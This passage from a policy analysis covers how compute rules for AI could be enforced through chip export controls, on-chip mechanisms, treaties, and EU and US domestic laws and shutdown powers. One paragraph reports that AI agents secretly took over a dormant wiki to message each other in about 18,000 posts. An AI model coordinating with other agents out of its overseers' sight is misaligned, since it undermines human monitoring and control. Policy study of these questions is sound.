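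Governments in Southeast Asia have been more cooperative, but they act under their own laws. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025). Malaysia later introduced a permit rule for exports of US AI chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the rule depends on a possible link to weapons of mass destruction, so it may not affect ordinary sales to Chinese technology companies. Singapore charged three men with fraud over suspected chip diversion, although the US-ASEAN Business Council notes that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's export controls.

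The November 2026 rule puts pressure on companies' governments as well as the companies themselves. If a country tolerates evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security may downgrade the country's status in the export-control system, which would affect many goods besides chips.

### Pressure from outside the host state

An exporter can punish a refusal without entering the country, most directly by denying future licenses. This is powerful while the world's stock of chips is growing quickly. Suppose a country has 5% of the world's AI compute when sellers cut it off. If everyone else's compute triples each year, as the world total did in 2025, the country's share falls to about 0.6% in two years. The share would fall less if the country could smuggle chips or make its own, as China does.

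Listing companies can also provoke retaliation. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to many companies owned by listed firms. China tightened its export controls on rare earths soon afterward, and in November the United States suspended the new restrictions for a year as part of a trade truce. According to Legis1, lawmakers were still complaining about a stalled Entity List at a hearing in July 2026. BIS did add Megaspeed and six other companies that November.

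Suppliers and banks can be easier to reach than the company holding the chips. US rules forbid anyone to finance or service a controlled item if they know its export was illegal. Nvidia can therefore withhold repairs and support, and a bank may decide that serving a chip reseller is too risky. Russia's experience suggests that pressure on banks can have an effect. In December 2023, the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they supported Russia's military industry, and many Chinese and Turkish banks restricted payments from Russia in the following months.

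Prosecutors can also wait for suspects to travel. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at Vancouver airport in 2018 at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians days later and released them the day Meng went free in 2021. Many suspects stay away. Steven Chang, the Supermicro manager in the alleged diversion scheme, has not appeared in court, although the indictment presumably limits where he can travel safely.

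All of these measures can deter the next shipment, but they don't stop the chips that have already arrived.

### Fixing conditions at the time of sale

On-chip mechanisms might make compute rules enforceable in states that refuse to cooperate. The argument is that a seller can set conditions when it sells a chip, and that the chip applies them to every later owner without the host state's consent. A government would then gain little by refusing.

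rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, turns this into a specific proposal. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in many countries could have imported up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. Burga would have lowered the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, unless the chips had certified security features. To qualify, a chip would have to show that it had not moved to a forbidden destination or become much less useful for forbidden work, and resist tampering. The exemption Burga wanted to change is gone, but BIS could put a similar condition in the licenses that Malaysian and other buyers now need.

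Each premise runs into difficulties if the host state is determined to resist:

| Premise | Chips kept offline | Laws forbidding the feature | Domestic chips | Stockpiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller fixes the conditions | Holds | Fails if buyers can manage without the chip | Fails: the domestic maker sets the terms | Fails for chips sold earlier |
| The conditions travel with the chip | Holds | Holds until someone disables the feature, perhaps with official help | Fails: there are no foreign conditions to carry | Holds only for chips that already had the feature |
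| The chip acts without the host's consent | Fails for reports, holds for an expiring license | The host can block reports and help owners attack a license | Fails | Fails if owners must install new firmware |

The second premise is the strongest, because a device key stays with the device through any number of resales. That helps against smugglers in a country whose government is indifferent or understaffed. But a government that wants to defeat the feature can provide laboratories and legal protection, and it can order companies to buy from domestic suppliers. Burga would not treat security features as a reason to sell more chips to China or Russia, because a state might get around them. The proposal is therefore meant mainly for allies and neutral countries, where refusal is less of a problem.

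### A chip that reports and a chip that stops

A chip that only reports its location keeps working if its owner disconnects it. A missing report is still a lead, as Burga points out, but only while most honest owners let their chips report. Suppose a country has 100,000 exported chips. Smugglers have diverted 2,000, none of which report, and 2% of the other 98,000 fail to report for innocent reasons. About half of the chips that don't report have been diverted. If the government then forbids all its companies to let their chips report, none of the 100,000 chips report, and only 2% of them have been diverted. BIS would know that the government had refused, and could punish it, but could no longer use missing reports to decide which chips to look for.

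Expiring licenses can put pressure on a chip's owner even if the chip reports nothing. If licenses last a month and the exporter stops renewing them after a dispute with the host state, chips there will slow down or stop within a month. Keeping them offline doesn't help, because a chip stops by default when its license isn't renewed. Refusing to cooperate would therefore be much less effective, provided that the host state couldn't break the mechanism or use older chips.

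The power to withhold licenses gives the exporting government leverage, but it also makes the chips much harder to sell, because a withheld license could shut down a hospital's AI system as well as a military laboratory's. A location report may expose a smuggler, but it doesn't disable the chips.

### China's response to the H20

China raised this concern in 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US limits. BIS restricted the H20 that April, and in July the Trump administration said it would allow sales again. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip.

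The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that US experts had revealed that tracking and remote-shutdown technologies for Nvidia's chips were mature, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily (2025). The regulator relied on China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow remote access or control (Fortune, 2025).

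The regulator published no technical evidence, and tracking technology can be mature without being in the H20. But its worry about future tracking was reasonable. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which already has device keys, and by December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional location software. China also has reason to worry about a foreign government influencing chips in its important computer systems. The United States applies the same logic to Chinese products, and BIS is implementing a rule to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of connected cars.

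The US government has good reasons to want evidence of how the chips are used. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch told a House committee that any company operating in China can be legally compelled to cooperate with the military and intelligence services. If he is right, a civilian buyer that wants to keep its promise about end use may be unable to. The Chinese government can also decide whether a US officer may check how the chips are being used.

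Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the weeks after the summons, according to press reports, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. China was also slow to accept the more powerful H200 after the United States approved its sale. Nvidia had sold none there by February 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and only a "very small quantity" had arrived by mid-July, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

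Fear of tracking was probably only part of the reason. Beijing also wants to create demand for Chinese chips, and officials were reportedly offended when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Still, the episode seriously undermines the first premise of the hardware argument, because a host state that distrusts the conditions can refuse the chips, and may do so even before any tracking feature exists.

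Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, objected that the conditions on H200 sales would depend on Chinese buyers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* described an investigation that found empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. A visit before approval might have exposed an empty office and would have required no new chip feature, but it would have needed Beijing's permission.

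### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq and North Korea both refused nuclear inspections, with very different results. Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998, and inspectors did not return until November 2002. In the meantime, US intelligence agencies relied on satellite images, purchase records and informants. Most of the agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, partly because it was buying aluminum tubes that they thought were for enriching uranium. After about three months of renewed inspections, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived program and that the tubes were probably for rockets. The American search after the invasion also found no revived program.

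For AI, an order for cooling equipment or a rise in a site's power use could mislead analysts in the same way. A state that refuses inspections may be hiding a forbidden training run, protecting unrelated military secrets, or trying to look stronger than it is.

Outsiders correctly suspected North Korea's violation but couldn't stop it. Inspectors' samples from 1992 suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it declared, and satellite images pointed to two sites where it might be hiding the waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit those sites in 1993, expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Satellites continued to show activity at its main reactor site, and seismometers detected all six of its announced tests. But neither could reveal everything inside the buildings, and in 2010 North Korea surprised a visiting American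 scientist, Siegfried Hecker, by showing him a modern enrichment plant.

The early evidence depended on access before the refusal. A list of chip serial numbers from an inspection could likewise remain useful after a state expelled the inspectors, because it would show which chips had been there. But a secret training run doesn't produce a signal that outsiders can detect, as an underground explosion does. The first sign might be a surprisingly capable model, which the state could keep secret.

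### What a treaty between rivals would need

An exporting country can act alone and refuse a sale on suspicion, without proof that the buyer has done anything wrong. A treaty between the United States and China would need both governments' consent and would bind both. American data centers would have to admit inspectors or accept devices that Chinese experts had examined. The treaty would also have to cover Huawei's chips and existing stockpiles, which an exporting country can leave out of its licensing rules.

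Neither government would likely accept chips that its rival could switch off. Letting owners issue licenses while the other side monitored them would avoid this problem, but an owner could then keep its chips running after a breach. The treaty would have to rely more on early detection and penalties that both sides accepted in advance.

A treaty would need to define refusal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that verification has no benchmark without clear rules. The treaty could set a deadline for each visit, state which areas an operator may cover up, and name a body to settle disputes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which has no right to refuse. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a demand is a public accusation. Frequent routine visits would make asking for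 access less of a diplomatic event.

Withdrawal from a compute agreement would be particularly difficult to handle. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but a cluster of 200,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. If inspections and limits ended when a state gave notice, a state with such a cluster could finish six training runs of that size during the notice period. Inspections and limits would have to stay in force until the withdrawal took effect, and the other side would need to be able to respond as soon as anyone blocked them.

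## Whether domestic regulation needs hardware mechanisms

A regulator at home can demand access that a treaty inspector has to negotiate for. The case against putting hardware mechanisms into domestic rules has three premises:

1. The regulator can make developers hand over documents, search their premises and protect employees who report them.
2. The developers that matter are few and easy to find, since they need huge sites and sell their models to the public.
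3. The regulator can fine a developer that breaks the rules, or stop it from operating.

If all three are true, chips don't need to report on their owners, because the regulator can question the owners directly.

### Necessary, useful or worth the money

A hardware mechanism is necessary for a rule if no combination of legal powers and ordinary software could enforce the rule well enough. It is useful if it makes enforcement at all more effective or less intrusive. It is cost-effective if it does so more cheaply than the alternatives.

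Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator wants to catch 90% of false compute reports, and that documents and informants would reveal 70%. Adding yearly audits would raise this to 92%, while adding meters in the chips instead would raise it to 95%. The meters would be useful but not necessary, because audits would meet the target. If the audits cost $20 million a year and the meters $100 million, the meters would be worth choosing only if catching the additional 3% was worth at least $80 million a year.

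*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that reporting and licensing rules like the EU's can work using cloud providers' records, customer checks, software that classifies workloads, and control over access to cloud accounts. It also rates signed reports from a chip's protected area as a strong fit for domestic regulation, although the rules can work without them. It rates hardware off-switches as a poor fit for domestic use.

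### What three laws make developers disclose

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the act closely follows California's SB 53. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules for models that pose systemic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | As in California |
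| Main disclosures | Notice to the Commission, serious incidents, and technical documentation on request | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, with incidents due within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

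The EU requires developers' technical documentation to include the number of operations, the training time and the energy used, so officials can check whether the figures are consistent. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10²⁵ operations but reports 8 × 10²⁴ to stay under the threshold. On H100s, the unreported 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 8.3 million chip-hours, cost about $17 million at $2 an hour, and use nearly 12 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The developer would have to falsify its bills and scheduling records to match, and rely on everyone who worked on the model not to report it.

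These checks are weaker at a very large company. At one with 200,000 H100s, for example, the missing chip-hours would be less than 0.5% of a year's supply. But such a company probably already has several models above the threshold, so it has less reason to hide another.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how many operations they used. A developer could try to avoid the law by saying nothing, and California's attorney general would have to find out through subpoenas or informants, although a company with more than $500 million in revenue is hard to overlook.

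The second premise is weaker in Europe, where there is no revenue condition. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations now costs about $14 million, which many companies can afford. A run of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million.

### The EU's powers and their first use

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes three main powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Christoph doesn't list a power to search a developer's offices without warning, which EU competition officials have. The first premise is therefore only partly true in Europe, but legislators could add this power without changing any chips.

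Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover also applies to false or misleading answers. For a company the size of Google's parent, that is more than €9 billion. The summary of the article on compliancehub.wiki gives the same percentage, but Christoph puts the maximum for withholding information at 1%.

The Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost €24 million a year, which is small compared with the possible fines. A hardware mechanism that added €10 to the cost of each of 10 million chips would cost €100 million, and the Office would still need people to read the reports.

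The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first tool. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews described a tougher test of the rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Public accounts so far mention no fines.

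One OpenAI incident shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether self-reporting works. Researchers found that the company's AI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, using it to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI publicly confirmed this on September 5. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reports from chips would probably not have exposed the problem, because chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether they are running agents on a wiki or answering customers.

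California and New York face a different problem because the federal government may challenge their laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over AI laws that the attorney general considers unconstitutional (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). If a court struck down SB 53, a hardware mechanism couldn't replace the legal duty that the law had imposed.

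### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Events in June 2026 support the third premise, that a regulator can stop a developer it knows about. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from accessing either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

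Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Some US organizations got Mythos back after government approval on June 26. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

The government needed only a letter to get two of the world's most advanced models taken offline the same day. Anthropic had trouble complying because it lacked identity checks, which a chip feature wouldn't have provided. But Anthropic was a known company that obeyed, so the case doesn't show that a government could find a developer in hiding or stop one that refused to comply. The episode also concerned access to finished models, which is easier to observe than a training run.

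It also doesn't show that the order made anyone safer. A senior official told FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found, according to Amazon's report. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. Counting chips or operations wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was about how dangerous the model was.

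### Shutdown by the operator

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its models during research and monitors them after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that OpenAI can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

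In 35 seconds, 100,000 H100s would perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or one seven-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The delay therefore hardly matters for a rule on the size of training runs. The operator's system is also much faster than letting a monthly chip license expire, but it works only if the operator is willing and able to use it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to stop their models and cut off users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident, and officials would then check compliance through audits, system data or visits. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't require any new chip feature.

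A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, who introduced the bill, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would only partly change this, because it applies to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that kept a dangerous model to itself would be exempt.

### Where ordinary enforcement falls short

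Even a regulator with full legal powers could miss some breaches. The fairest way to choose a remedy is to compare those that would work and pick the one that exposes the least information and gives officials the least control beyond what the rule requires.

Ordinary law can usually deal with **false or late reports**. Suppose 30 people know that a report is false, and each has a 5% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. With five people, it falls to 23%. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers, described in *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026), and rewards could raise the odds further. A regulator could also require cloud providers to send it usage totals directly, instead of relying on the developer's figures.

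A signed count from the chips would be more valuable if AI systems did most of the work and few employees knew about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests adapting the performance counters in current chips for domestic use, at least where providers cooperate. But a developer willing to forge its records might also tamper with the counters. Domestic regulators may find it simpler to have an independent auditor copy the scheduling records as they are created, which requires only software.

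The case for hardware is stronger when trade secrets make an audit difficult. A regulator can compel a company to disclose secrets, but every official who sees them could leak them. Legal limits on access can partly address this risk. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft EU procedure under which companies under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. Similar restrictions could apply to the people who examine a developer's code. A chip that reported only whether a training run had crossed the threshold would reveal even less, if the regulator could trust the report. Hardware could then be the least intrusive option, even if it isn't necessary.

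The benefit depends on keeping the report that short. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests collecting only a few critical items, such as whether a run passed a compute threshold or snapshots of the model's weights, and leaving out the training data. But the weights are the model's parameters, so a full snapshot would hand over the company's most valuable secret.

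**Stolen chips and hijacked clusters** are a different problem because whoever takes control of the chips won't report to the regulator. The owner, though, has every reason to report a theft. A lock that the owner controls, like the one used to disable a stolen phone, could make the chips much less attractive to thieves, and owners could buy it voluntarily. If intruders or an AI system took over a cluster's management software, the lock might help too, but so would a separate control network or someone who can switch off the building's power, and none of these requires giving the government a key.

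Small owners are harder to monitor through documents because there are so many of them, though most can't approach a training threshold alone. Suppose 10,000 of them own chips and 10 are pooling theirs for an illegal training run. A reporting feature in every chip would put 9,990 innocent owners under surveillance to find the other 10. Investigators could instead use sales records to identify unusually large buyers, which would intrude much less on privacy, and they could look for the shared servers that coordinate a pooled run.

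This could change if dangerous models needed much less compute. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, and documents might no longer be enough to keep track of all the owners. But chip meters would also need lower limits, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that limits low enough to stop small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

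Finally, **a government can exempt itself**. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Building the rules into chips wouldn't solve this, because a government that controls the rules could order chips without them or approve its own licenses. Courts, legislators and independent inspectors with security clearances are better placed to restrain the government. A chip could in theory require approval from several independent bodies, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this idea as speculative and a poor fit for domestic regulation.

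### Privacy and constitutional limits

A company that receives a subpoena can ask a judge to narrow it before handing anything over. A chip that automatically reports to a government server every hour would give its owner no comparable chance to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to seek a judge's review before complying. Courts allow more searches in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms sales, but the Court in *Patel* read that exception narrowly.

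Bernabei and colleagues compare on-chip checks to the 2016 dispute over whether Apple had to help the FBI get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the court ruled, so the case left open how far the government can force a company to weaken its security. They also think AI companies may resist less than privacy critics expect, because the leading ones had volunteered to share safety information. But volunteering information is different from accepting a permanent monitor, and the companies' relations with Washington have changed a lot since 2024.

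A chip that needs a license to run also raises a free speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment protections. When US law allows officials to license speech at all, it generally calls for clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court. By contrast, a chip with an expiring license would stop running if officials did nothing.

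### Abuse of a shutdown power

The June withdrawal showed both how effective legal powers can be and how few limits they may have. An executive order of June 2 had said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it broadly. The lawyer Brian Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, described the controls on Anthropic as "unprecedented". Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already criticized the executive order for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

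Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now licenses frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for these models in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered. He warns that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other. The case is hypothetical and Conner is a critic of the administration, but secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect.

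A government-held switch in the chips would make the danger worse. In June, Commerce needed Anthropic to carry out the order, and Anthropic could have challenged it in court before complying, at the risk of penalties. With its own switch, the government could have acted without the company's cooperation and shut down any other work on the same chips. The need for cooperation also slows justified orders, but courts and heavy fines can deal with most companies that refuse.

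Conner accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and calls for disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act includes some of these protections. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. But the shutdown would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. A company could therefore lose its main product for weeks because of a mistaken order. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and a shutdown under the bill could last that long or longer.
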